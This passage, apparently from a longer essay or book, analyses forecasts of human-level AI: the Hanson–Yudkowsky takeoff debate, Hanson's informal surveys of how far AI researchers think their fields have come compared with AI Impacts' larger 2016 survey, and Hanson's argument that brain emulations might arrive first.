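Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired Eurisko, but they drew different lessons from its failure. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that it had stalled because it had too little knowledge. He then founded Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until the system had enough to read and learn on its own. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that the bottleneck in AI was content and that the software was mere scaffolding. Hanson found this plausible. If they were right, a team that found a brilliant new architecture would still have to fill it with knowledge, so the team could not overtake everyone else in a week.

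Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play just as well. Cyc would keep at most a few simple mathematical facts, because the words had meaning only for the people reading them. Hanson objected that a person whose every word turned into a random symbol couldn't hold a conversation either. Yudkowsky then pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

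The chimpanzee example shows that a mind needs the right architecture before it can take in content, but not that a better architecture would make the content quick to acquire, which a sudden takeoff requires. Hanson's general claim is also easier to defend than his example, because a mind may well depend on a huge store of knowledge even if typing that knowledge in by hand is a hopeless way to build one.

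In a 2010 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky included in their book, Hanson compared minds to cities. He cited an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and he attributed that value mainly to how the people there are organised. Yet nobody, he argued, fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. The comparison illustrates his view of minds but gives little independent support for it. A programmer can also test thousands of versions of a program in the time it takes to plan one street, so software could improve quickly even if it improved detail by detail.

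### A vote in 2011 and a formula in 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. It addressed how quickly and how unequally control would shift, but not when the explosion would happen. Hanson (2011) reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, so Hanson lost seven votes and Yudkowsky thirteen. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and observed that contrarians usually win such debates.

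In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to state exactly what he and Hanson disagreed about. He called the central quantity the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. An AI uses its thinking to make itself a better thinker, through faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, and then uses the improved thinking to do the same again. The question is how large each gain is relative to the previous one, a ratio he again called k.

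Suppose an AI starts at 100 points on some scale of research ability and its first improvement is worth 10 points.

| Each gain funds a next gain that is | First four gains | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller (k = 0.8) | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 45 | 49 |
| the same size (k = 1) | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 20% larger (k = 1.2) | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 | 1,867 |

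If k is 0.8, the AI can never gain more than 50 points in total, but if k is 1.2, it gains more than that in the first four rounds and then rises far above its starting level.

Yudkowsky described three possible futures, which differ in the value of k. In a *fizzle*, k is below 1, perhaps because each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing than the last. In a *combustion*, k is slightly above 1. He thought this had been true of the world economy, which has grown at a roughly steady rate even though many clever people reinvest what they learn. In this future, growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work, and no single AI matters much beside seven billion people. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In an *explosion*, k is well above 1, because an AI can reinvest its gains in its own brain, which people have never been able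 to do.

The table omits the length of a round, which matters as much as k because Yudkowsky's explosion needs both short rounds and a high k. In the Chicago reactor, a small share of the neutrons came out late, so the neutron count took two minutes to double. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement completes a round every year or two, which gives its rivals time to copy it. An AI that can improve by rewriting software, or by buying or stealing existing computers, might finish a round in hours.

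The formula clarifies their disagreement but doesn't settle it, because neither man could measure k for a mind that improves itself. All of Hanson's growth data came from periods when human brains stayed the same, and Yudkowsky relied on the examples of evolution, a reactor and a few programs that had stalled.

### Bryan Caplan's doubt

In a 2013 Econlib post welcoming the book, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that progress would be gradual. He also gave two reasons to doubt that superintelligence would arrive at all. The first was that clever people do not seem to make themselves cleverer, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence. The second was that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.

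His readers quickly objected to the first reason because people with high IQs have no good way to alter their brains, whereas an AI could have access to its own code. The second reason is sound, but it doesn't establish where the gains level off. If k is 0.99 in the example above, the gains shrink every round but still add up to 1,000 points, which leaves the AI at eleven times its original ability. Caplan would need to show that the ceiling is close to human level, but he offered no evidence of this. Hanson accepted that machines could far surpass people and disputed only how that would happen.

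### Which premises bear on the date

Most of what the two sides argued about does not affect when human-level AI arrives. Leaks, trade and the price of emulated engineers affect who benefits from it and how unequally. The length of a round affects how fast progress is once AIs do the research. Someone could accept all of Hanson's arguments about copying and still expect human-level AI within ten years.

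The argument about content affects estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. If an AI needs most of what people know, and people have to enter it by hand, the work will take a very long time. Hanson noted that Cyc had collected only a small fraction of common-sense knowledge and gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI anytime soon. That conclusion depends on knowledge being entered slowly by hand, as well as on the importance of content. If machines could gather the knowledge themselves, human-level AI could arrive much sooner, even if content mattered just as much.

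Returns on reinvestment affect the date of human-level AI only if they are already high before AI reaches that level. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's scenario as a stupid AI making itself smarter until it passes us. In that scenario, the takeoff itself produces human-level AI, so the date depends on when somebody finds an architecture good enough to start it. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

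Hanson used the same point as a reason to expect a wait. He accepted that architecture can affect how fast an AI improves. Since he found an overnight takeoff so hard to believe, he also had to doubt that anyone would soon find an architecture capable of one. But this doubt applied only to one especially powerful kind of design, which human-level AI might not need. He based his 2008 date for hand-coded AI in general on the progress he had seen and on the opinions of people who had long worked in the field.

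## Asking researchers how far their field has come, 2012 to 2020

Four years after the debate, Hanson began asking people who had long worked in AI a more exact question. In August 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. When he spoke at the field's main conference in 1991, a listener asked how his work could be AI, since it used mathematics. By 2012 probability theory was ordinary in AI, and the talks made him think about how far the field had come. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote a sentence about each short video it was given. Human judges rated 2,247 pairs of videos and sentences, and thought the sentence was true in 26.7% of cases and described an event that stood out in 7.9%.

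A week later, in the blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human abilities in twenty years, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration, and he thought progress had slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. He concluded that if their answers were typical, human-level AI was at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries".

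### The question and the answers

Hanson kept asking researchers until 2017 how much of the distance to human ability their own field had covered in the last twenty years, and he added each reply to the post. This share is a *fraction-of-progress estimate*, measured from where the field stood twenty years earlier. If a field scored 10 on some scale in 1992 and 19 in 2012, and people score 100, it covered 9 of the 90 points that separated it from people in 1992, or 10%.

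Hanson asked only people who had spent at least twenty years in their field, and he wanted them to judge the field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might redefine it to cover only what had worked. For example, someone who set out in 1992 to make computers understand pictures could say in 2012 that the field was about recognising faces, and so report excellent progress. Hanson spelled out this second condition only in October 2013, when he already had about half a dozen answers, so the earlier respondents may not have applied it.

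Hanson's respondents were researchers he happened to meet. He met Melanie Mitchell at the Singularity Summit, where she was a speaker, Murray Shanahan at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and three others at a workshop on social computing. He met several more at private events and closed academic meetings, and Peter Norvig came to one of Hanson's talks.

| Added | Person | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
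|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few UAI attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer recorded |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer recorded |
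| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language and search | No figure; agreed with Cardie and Faltings | No answer recorded |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
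| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer recorded |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years only |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No answer recorded |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years only |
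| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer recorded |

Some replies do not fit the question well. Norvig said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, that answering deeper questions still had far to go, and that search engines had long been better than people at finding relevant pages. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how much scientists have learned about eyesight rather than how well computers see. Boden, who had written about AI since the 1970s, gave a figure that did not refer to any particular field.

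Hanson's usual summary was that AI had come 5 to 10% of the way with no noticeable acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the replies in a table, which fits the 5 to 10% figure fairly well. His claim about acceleration fits the answers from 2012 but not the later ones. Of the nine respondents with a recorded view on the pace, four thought it was rising, three thought it was steady and two thought it was falling. The page still opens by reporting a single case of acceleration, although its table has four.

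Kelley, Kautz and Legault all dated the change to a few years before they answered, which puts its start between about 2011 and 2013. Hanson's first respondents, who answered in 2012, could hardly have noticed it. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser cited an explanation from the AI scientist Stuart Russell. Russell said that several uses of AI had become good enough to make money, so even small improvements were worth large sums. He added that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

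### From a fraction to a date

A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years would, at that pace, take 400 years to cover all of it, with 380 still remaining. At 10%, the total would be 200 years, with 180 remaining. Cardie's estimate of 20% leaves 80 years, and Husfeldt's estimate leaves about 4,000.

The estimate is very sensitive to rounding when the fraction is small. An answer of 6% instead of 5% shortens the estimated total time to human-level AI by 67 years, while 21% instead of 20% shortens it by only five. Everyone who gave a single figure above 1% said 5, 10 or 20, which suggests they were choosing round numbers. If three of the five people who said 5% had said 10%, the median forecast from Hanson's survey would have roughly halved.

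Acceleration matters even more than rounding. Let D be the distance left, r the distance the field now covers in a year, and g the yearly growth of that rate. After t years the field has covered r(e^(gt) − 1)/g, and setting this equal to D gives the time left:

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gD/r)

A field that has come 10% of the way in 20 years has D = 90 points to go and moves at r = 0.5 points a year. At a constant rate, the rest would take 180 years. If the rate grows by 5% a year, it would take ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 years.

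| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Rate grows 2% a year | Rate grows 5% a year | Rate grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 185 | 92 | 53 |
| 5% | 380 | 108 | 60 | 37 |
| 10% | 180 | 76 | 46 | 29 |

At a constant rate, answers of 1% and 10% lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of eleven, but with 5% growth the factor is two. Hanson's respondents focused on the fraction, and many said nothing about the pace, which affects the forecast date more.

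A field could be accelerating even if its researchers report "no noticeable acceleration". If its rate of progress grows by 2% a year, it makes only about 22% more progress in the second decade of someone's career than in the first. Few people could detect that difference from memory in a field with no agreed scale. Yet if the growth continues, it cuts the wait from 180 years to 76.

The table also assumes that growth starts today from the average pace of the past twenty years. If the pace has been growing all along, it is already above that average. In the example with 10% done and 5% growth, this shortens the wait from 46 years to 38.

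In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) raised several points against Hanson's method, including whether such growth is likely to continue. Hanson's book about brain emulations, *The Age of Em*, uses the survey to argue that ordinary AI is centuries away. Alexander expected future research to go faster because of a larger economy, better supporting technology and more money for AI. Hanson had answered in the book that more research funding usually brings much less than a proportionate gain in progress. Alexander looked up the paper behind this claim and found that it concerned government spending on crop research. Elsewhere the book cites a broader study of research spending in 30 countries.

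AI researchers expected roughly the diminishing returns Hanson described. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked some of them how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half the research effort. The median answer was 30% less, which is close to a square-root rule, under which doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

Diminishing returns slow the acceleration but don't remove it. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research effort, then effort that grows by 10% a year speeds up progress by about 5% a year, enough to cut 180 years to 46. By then, the effort would have to be a hundred times its starting level. Nobody could train that many researchers so quickly, though cheaper computers and better software could do some of the work. Steady acceleration and two centuries at a flat pace are both demanding assumptions.

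### A larger survey and a much earlier date

In 2016, AI Impacts asked a much larger group Hanson's question. Each person named the research area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked in it. They compared where the area stood when they started, where it stood in 2016, and where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

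For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) took part, and their median career was six years long. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 111 answered the one about the fraction.

In 2020, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compared these answers with Hanson's. The method assumes that each field continues at the average pace its researchers reported, and that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level.

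| Group | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 people | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in field | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in field | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

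The figure of 372 years assumes an answer of 5% given in 2012. At that rate, the field would need 400 years in all, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020. The larger survey's median is only a tenth as long, so Hanson's "centuries" depends on whom he asked as well as on the method.

The larger 2016 survey also removed a puzzle that had made Hanson's question interesting. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had pointed out that researchers who gave a date for human-level AI put it 30 or 40 years away, while those who estimated what fraction of the way their field had come reported only 5 or 10% in twenty years. She suggested that the fraction question might have reached too few people, or people who worked in slow fields or were hard to impress. In 2016, respondents who were asked directly when machines would be 50% likely to do every task better and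 more cheaply than human workers gave a median answer of 40 years. That is 2056, the same year implied by the fractions in that survey, at least for the typical machine-learning researcher.

In AI Impacts' comparison, 67% of the 2016 respondents also thought that progress was speeding up, against 44% of those who answered the question in Hanson's survey. In the main report of the 2016 results, only 10% thought that progress had been faster in the first half of their career. If the majority were right and the acceleration continues, the waits in the table are too long.

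### Experience and acceleration

When AI Impacts showed Hanson the comparison in February 2020, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested limiting the 2016 sample in the same way. Doing so raised the estimated wait from 36 years to 142, though the higher figure comes from only eight people. The more experienced researchers gave longer forecasts, as Hanson had suspected, but experience accounts for only part of the gap between the two sets of results.

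If progress were steady, a researcher's experience should make no difference to the forecast. In a field that is 180 years from human level and moves at a constant pace, someone with 20 years of experience should say that it has covered 20/200 of the distance in that time, or 10%. Someone with five years should say 5/185, or 2.7%. Both answers imply a wait of 180 years. The forecasts differ only if the pace has changed or if the two people judge the same progress differently.

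AI Impacts considered that newcomers may have seen only the years of fast progress, which would make their forecast the better one if that pace continues. It also considered that they may overestimate the significance of recent advances.

Accelerating progress can explain much of the gap between the veterans' and newcomers' forecasts, but probably not all of it. Suppose newcomers have five years of experience and veterans twenty, and the field made no progress in the first fifteen. Even then, the veterans' average pace would be a quarter of the newcomers', and their forecast only four times as long. Counted from 2016, when people answered, the veterans' median wait was 146 years, more than five times the newcomers' 28. The rest may come from differences in judgement, the fields people came from, or chance, which matters a great deal with only eight veterans.

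Grace and colleagues asked researchers when they expected machines to outdo people at every task, and found that seniority, measured from the start of a researcher's doctorate, did not predict the answer. If long experience teaches people that human-level AI is centuries away, veterans should give later dates. Hanson believed they did not think about their experience when they named a year. The other possibility is that they did not regard their estimates of how far their field had come as a forecast.

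The 2016 survey had its own bias, towards people newer to the field. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues considered the differences between the two groups small. But if more experienced researchers think their field has further to go, a representative sample would have produced a median somewhat later than 2056.

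### Why Hanson trusted the veterans

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson called people who have been in a research area for a long time the "best reliable source" on how close human-level AI is, because they have seen many problems and techniques and know what it takes to solve a hard problem. In the 1960s, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they did not appreciate how varied other tasks are. A veteran can admire AlphaGo and also list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most problems. Hanson said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought human-level AI was close.

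Hanson also had a reason to prefer the fraction to a date, even when the same person gives both. Construal-level theory, from psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones, and that when they think abstractly they trust simple theories and overlook messy details. In Hanson's example, people readily expect to be happily married in life, but when asked whether their current relationship will go well next week, they think of everything that still has to be worked out. Similarly, a question about AI in general encourages abstract thinking, while asking researchers about the last twenty years of their own work reminds them of the problems nobody has solved.

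The 2016 survey gives Hanson good grounds for distrusting researchers' direct estimates of when AI will reach human level. Respondents gave a median of 40 years until AI could do every task but 90 until it could do every occupation, the kind of mismatch between abilities and jobs that he had complained of. Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. Those asked when the chance of AI doing every task would reach 50% said 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

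Muehlhauser had a related worry that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems to need a known path and a later one seems overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of past forecasts, he thought the median date for human-level AI had moved about a year later with each passing year. If so, we can learn little about AI from a forecast of 40 years.

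These are reasons to doubt the direct answers, but they don't make the fractions reliable. Neither survey asked the fraction question in two different forms, as the 2016 survey did with dates. There is also some evidence that the fractions are inconsistent. Answers from respondents who named machine learning as a whole as their area imply human-level performance 32 years after 2020, while answers from those who named a narrower area imply 44 years. These figures conflict because the whole field can hardly reach human level before the typical part of it does.

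That comparison is also a rough test of Hanson's theory. Narrow questions did produce longer waits, as he would predict, but the 12-year difference is too small to explain why his own survey gave a wait more than 300 years longer than the larger survey did.

Hanson also put a condition on the argument, telling AI Impacts that past experience is a guide only while the field stays in a similar regime, with the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." By then three of his respondents had reported that the pace picked up in the early 2010s, and Russell had described a large change in incentives. Hanson knew about the boom and thought it resembled earlier ones. His respondents' long memories are valuable if he was right about that, but they aren't enough to establish it.

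### Who and what the surveys left out

Apart from requiring twenty years' experience, Hanson followed no rule in choosing his respondents or their fields. Muehlhauser used "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a sample with no objective basis. He gave more weight to a survey of the hundred most cited living AI scientists, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do most human professions by 2050. Alexander complained that Hanson had passed over published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favour of informal conversations, yet had asked no neuroscientists when he estimated the date of brain emulation. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson did not defend the survey. He described the likelihood of his scenario as a side topic on which he claimed less expertise.

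Both surveys covered an odd selection of fields. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area. AI Impacts noted that such fields might matter for human-level AI, in which case a survey of machine-learning researchers would miss some of the progress still needed. The 2016 respondents also worked in the branch of AI that was then advancing fastest, so they would naturally report more progress than AI researchers in general.

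Fields that have already reached human level are hard to include in an estimate of the time remaining. AI Impacts left out four answers of 100% or more from the 2016 survey because it wanted to know how much progress remained in the other fields. The median in Hanson's survey is almost the same whether constraint satisfaction is counted as zero years away or left out, because so many of the other answers cluster at 5%. These fields matter more as evidence of how uneven progress is. Faltings reported that computers had outdone people at constraint satisfaction since the early 1990s, while Husfeldt reported that they had barely begun on another task.

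Because the spread is so wide, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of the median field. Hanson argued in his book that AI with broad human-level abilities probably needs human-level abilities in most fields, so it should take even longer than the two to four centuries he gave for half of them. That follows if each field is a separate task that needs its own solution, but some fields are better described as methods. Knowledge representation, for example, is a way of storing what a machine knows, and a machine that learns to answer questions in some other way doesn't need that field to be solved.

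Hanson's second condition, that people judge the field as they saw it twenty years earlier, makes this problem worse. It sensibly stopped them from counting only their successes, but it also kept old approaches in the sample after researchers might have found better ones. A shipbuilder in 1820 could have accurately described how slowly sailing ships were getting faster, but his account would have been a poor way to predict the speed of later steamships.

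### What 5% of the way means

None of the respondents had a scale for measuring the distance. A speech recognition program might get 40% of words wrong at first and 20% wrong after twenty years of work, while people get 5% wrong. In percentage points, it has covered 20 of the 35 separating it from people, or 57% of the distance, and at that pace it needs another 15 years. In halvings of the error rate, it has made one of the three it needs and has 40 years to go. A customer who finds the program useless until it gets nine words in ten right would say that it has made no progress. Norvig judged translation the same way when he remarked that it had gone "from not usable to usable". Progress measured by usability shows nothing for years and then a sudden advance.

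Nobody asked the respondents which kind of scale they had in mind. A straight-line forecast works only if progress on that scale is steady over time, and Hanson's question did not ensure this.

A question in the 2016 survey provides a rough check on the result. AI Impacts told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in the previous ten years, and asked how much less progress there would have been if it had become only five times cheaper. The median answer was half as much. So the pace that researchers had observed depended heavily on falling hardware prices, and extending that pace for 372 years means assuming that prices keep falling at the same rate. Hardware would end up about 10^48 times cheaper, which is almost certainly beyond what physics allows.

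The extrapolation must be wrong somewhere, but the check does not show whether 372 years is too long or too short. If hardware stops improving long before the 372 years are up, progress could slow down and human-level AI could take even longer. But a human brain is a physical object of modest size, so it is hard to believe that a machine needs anything like 10^48 times more computing to match one. If it needs far less, researchers' percentages must at some point begin to climb much faster than they did between 1992 and 2012. A third possibility is that AI may be limited more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of computing, which would make hardware a poor guide to how much progress remains. Hanson could not easily accept this explanation, because he had suggested in his book that better hardware made most better algorithms possible.

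He continued to rely on the straight-line figure. In a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, he said that at the rate researchers reported, the gradual accumulation of better software would take two to four centuries to reach human level. That left time for another route to get there first, and he expected it to be brain emulation.

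## The brain-emulation economy and the claim that emulations come first

Hanson calls a brain emulation an *em*, a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that brain would. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that ems were a good guess for the first human-level AI, and he spent most of the book describing the economy that would follow. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the future was important enough to justify a book on every scenario with at least a 1% chance, and that ems met that standard.

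### What an em needs

To run an old program on a new computer, people can study the program, guess how it works and write a replacement, or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. The emulator runs the program unchanged, so nobody has to understand the program. Hanson proposed to move a human mind onto a computer in the same way, with models of brain cells serving as the emulator.

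A brain-emulation economy requires three technologies. Scanners have to record a brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's type, location and connections. Scientists need a working model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Computers have to run all those models for less than a worker's pay.

Hanson told Horgan that none of the three was good enough yet but that all probably would be "within roughly a century". How long that takes depends on how much of a cell's inner structure the models have to include. In a talk about the book, Hanson said a century would be about enough even in the worst case. In 2008 he had estimated that ems would arrive in two to six decades.

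Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast hosted by the investor Jim Rutt, why he expected the models to stay manageable. A device that processes signals usually keeps the parts that carry them separate from everything else, as insulation does for a wire. If brains work this way, a model can leave out most of a cell's chemistry. Rutt answered that evolution links things that a competent designer would keep separate. Hanson acknowledged that the details that matter "could be a lot", so his estimate of a century depends on whether brains do isolate their signals this way, which nobody has yet established.

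### An economy of copies

A company that needs a thousand programmers could find one excellent programmer, scan her brain and run a thousand copies. Rival companies could do the same with other people, so competition would push an em's wage down towards the cost of running it. Hanson estimated that almost all wages, even those of highly skilled ems, would fall to less than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of a thousand different people were competing for jobs and engineers had found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

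Humans could not live on such wages and would all have to retire. They would start out owning all the capital, which would grow as fast as the economy, so as a group they would quickly become very rich. But Hanson warned that people who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged beforehand for insurance or some way of sharing the gains.

As in Hanson's 1998 model, the economy would grow faster because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. He expected the economy to double every month or so. He thought a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. It would live through some 83 years in a month, so its whole career would fit into one doubling of the economy.

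Most ems would be short-lived copies. In one of Hanson's examples, an em plumber remembers twenty years of working only two hours a day. Each morning, a thousand copies of him set out, each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. He and his copies therefore spend about 99% of their combined time working.

Hanson told MIT IDE in 2016 that the shift to an em economy could take as little as five years once ems appeared, and that the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

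Little of the basic economics requires the workers to be copies of people, and Hanson told Rutt that growth would speed up whether ems or another kind of AI came first. But the book's account of the workers does depend on their being ems, who would still fall in love, practise religion and need rest because their minds began as human ones.

### Two forecasts and a narrow margin

Hanson concluded that ems would come first because ordinary AI would take two to four centuries at the pace researchers had reported to him, while ems would take about one. Assuming steady progress, ordinary AI would be a quarter of the way to human level when ems arrive if it takes 400 years in all, and halfway if it takes 200. The book therefore expects it to be less than halfway, which leaves plenty of work for ems.

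If ems arrive in about 100 years and ordinary AI needs 125, ordinary AI will be four fifths of the way there when they arrive. If it needs less than 100, it will come first. The larger 2016 survey of AI researchers implied about 40 years, which would put ordinary AI some six decades ahead of ems. Hanson could therefore be right about when ems will arrive and still be wrong that they will come first. At the lower end of his range, ordinary AI takes only twice as long as ems, and the two surveys differ by much more than a factor of two.

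Hanson's own reasoning also implies that ems could shorten the wait for human-level AI. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he converted three centuries of AI progress into twenty doublings of the world economy, at fifteen years each. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. He thought this would still leave room for an age of ems, because they would run so fast that ten months would feel like at least ten centuries to them.

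This conversion assumes that AI progress depends on economic growth, not just on time. But if growth after ems would speed up AI research, a boom in AI spending before ems should too. If the resources going into AI began to double three times as often as they did in the years Hanson's respondents were describing, the same logic would shrink 300 years to 100, and ordinary AI would arrive at the same time as ems.

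Critics of straight-line forecasts compare AI progress to compound interest. A dollar that earns 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars and only another 24 to become ten billion, so an owner with a tenth of the final sum has already waited 90% of the time. AI may similarly be close to human level while its abilities still seem far below it. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities could do very little office work.

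In a post announcing a bet, Hanson made another argument that did not rely on the survey. He wrote that rebuilding a complex system from scratch, such as a language or a legal code, is hugely expensive when the existing one already contains a lot of finely adjusted detail. The human mind is among the most intricate systems known, and the economy has adapted to it, so he expected new minds that could inherit all of that detail at once to have a strong advantage.

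This is a good reason to want an em but a weaker reason to expect one early, since a copy can be very valuable and still take a century to make. A program that learns from billions of pages of human writing also takes in much of the detail that minds contain, without a brain scan.

### Objections to ems coming first

In *Book Review*, Alexander pointed out that engineers have usually built technologies without first understanding or copying their biological counterparts. Cars don't have artificial muscles, the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings, and power plants don't burn fuel the way cells do. Hanson could answer that making an em requires only copying a brain, not understanding it, but Alexander thought even slavish copying of biology was very hard. The OpenWorm team, which was trying to simulate a tiny worm, was then reluctant to claim that its simulation much resembled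 a real one, and a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a famous failure. He wrote that AI programs were beating chess grandmasters while emulation researchers were "still struggling to make a worm that will wriggle".

Rutt put human-level AI 20 to 80 years away, most likely about 50. He thought there would be little point in ems after that, because people can hold only about seven items in working memory, whereas software might hold a hundred. He also thought ems would be hard to finance, because a company can sell an AI product at every stage of its improvement, but an unfinished em is worth very little.

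Hanson agreed that an em is all or nothing, but replied that most of the work on scanners, computers and cell models would go ahead for other purposes, and that the hope of immortality might attract money near the end. He also argued that ems need fewer new insights than ordinary AI, because they mainly require larger scans, cheaper computers and more cell models. But the long forecast for ordinary AI that he drew from his survey assumed a steady accumulation of small advances, not a great insight. If both routes depend on long, gradual work, needing fewer insights is a weak reason to expect ems first.

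Work on ems might also make ordinary AI arrive sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would be a mostly safe form of advanced AI, but argues that partial emulations would come well before a whole one. Researchers who had worked out how part of the brain learns could then use that method in ordinary software.

*The Age of Em* partly answers this by assuming that brains will remain poorly understood even after people can copy them, so engineers could change an em's speed and make a few small adjustments but couldn't usefully reorganise it. That may be true of the first ems, but a model of brain tissue is much easier to study than living tissue, since researchers can run it thousands of times, or remove a piece and then restore it. Alexander expected ems to speed up brain science for this reason, and a good model of part of a brain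 would offer some of the same advantage before ems exist. Nobody knows how much that would help AI, but it makes it less likely that ems would exist for a long time while ordinary AI lagged far behind.

In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argued that ems could matter even if ordinary software had already taken over most mental work. Old technologies often survive beside new ones when tasks vary widely, as wood has survived beside steel. Humans lose jobs to software partly because their brains can't use better hardware. Ems could use it, so they might win back many of those jobs.

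Hanson thought ems would do best at work that requires a broad view, such as running a company. Programmers can always add a separate piece of code, and the software becomes harder to change as it ages. Evolution had to fit each new ability into a skull of limited size, so it kept reorganising the existing brain. Hanson concluded that brains combine many considerations better than software does and decay more slowly.

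With this argument, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that the book would prove a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. But the 80% is for a weaker claim, that a substantial share of world income will go to pay for ems' work soon after ems become as cheap as the median worker. Hanson thought that even a 10% share would keep the book fairly relevant. The weaker claim could hold even if other AI had by then been doing most of the world's mental work for decades.

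The argument also relied on AI remaining narrow. Hanson told Rutt that a neural network trained on chess could only play chess, and that developers started again from a blank network for each new problem. That was a fair description of much of the field at the time. Since then, developers have trained language models that can each write software, translate text and summarise legal documents, so brains no longer have a clear advantage in breadth.

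### The bets with Fox and Barnett

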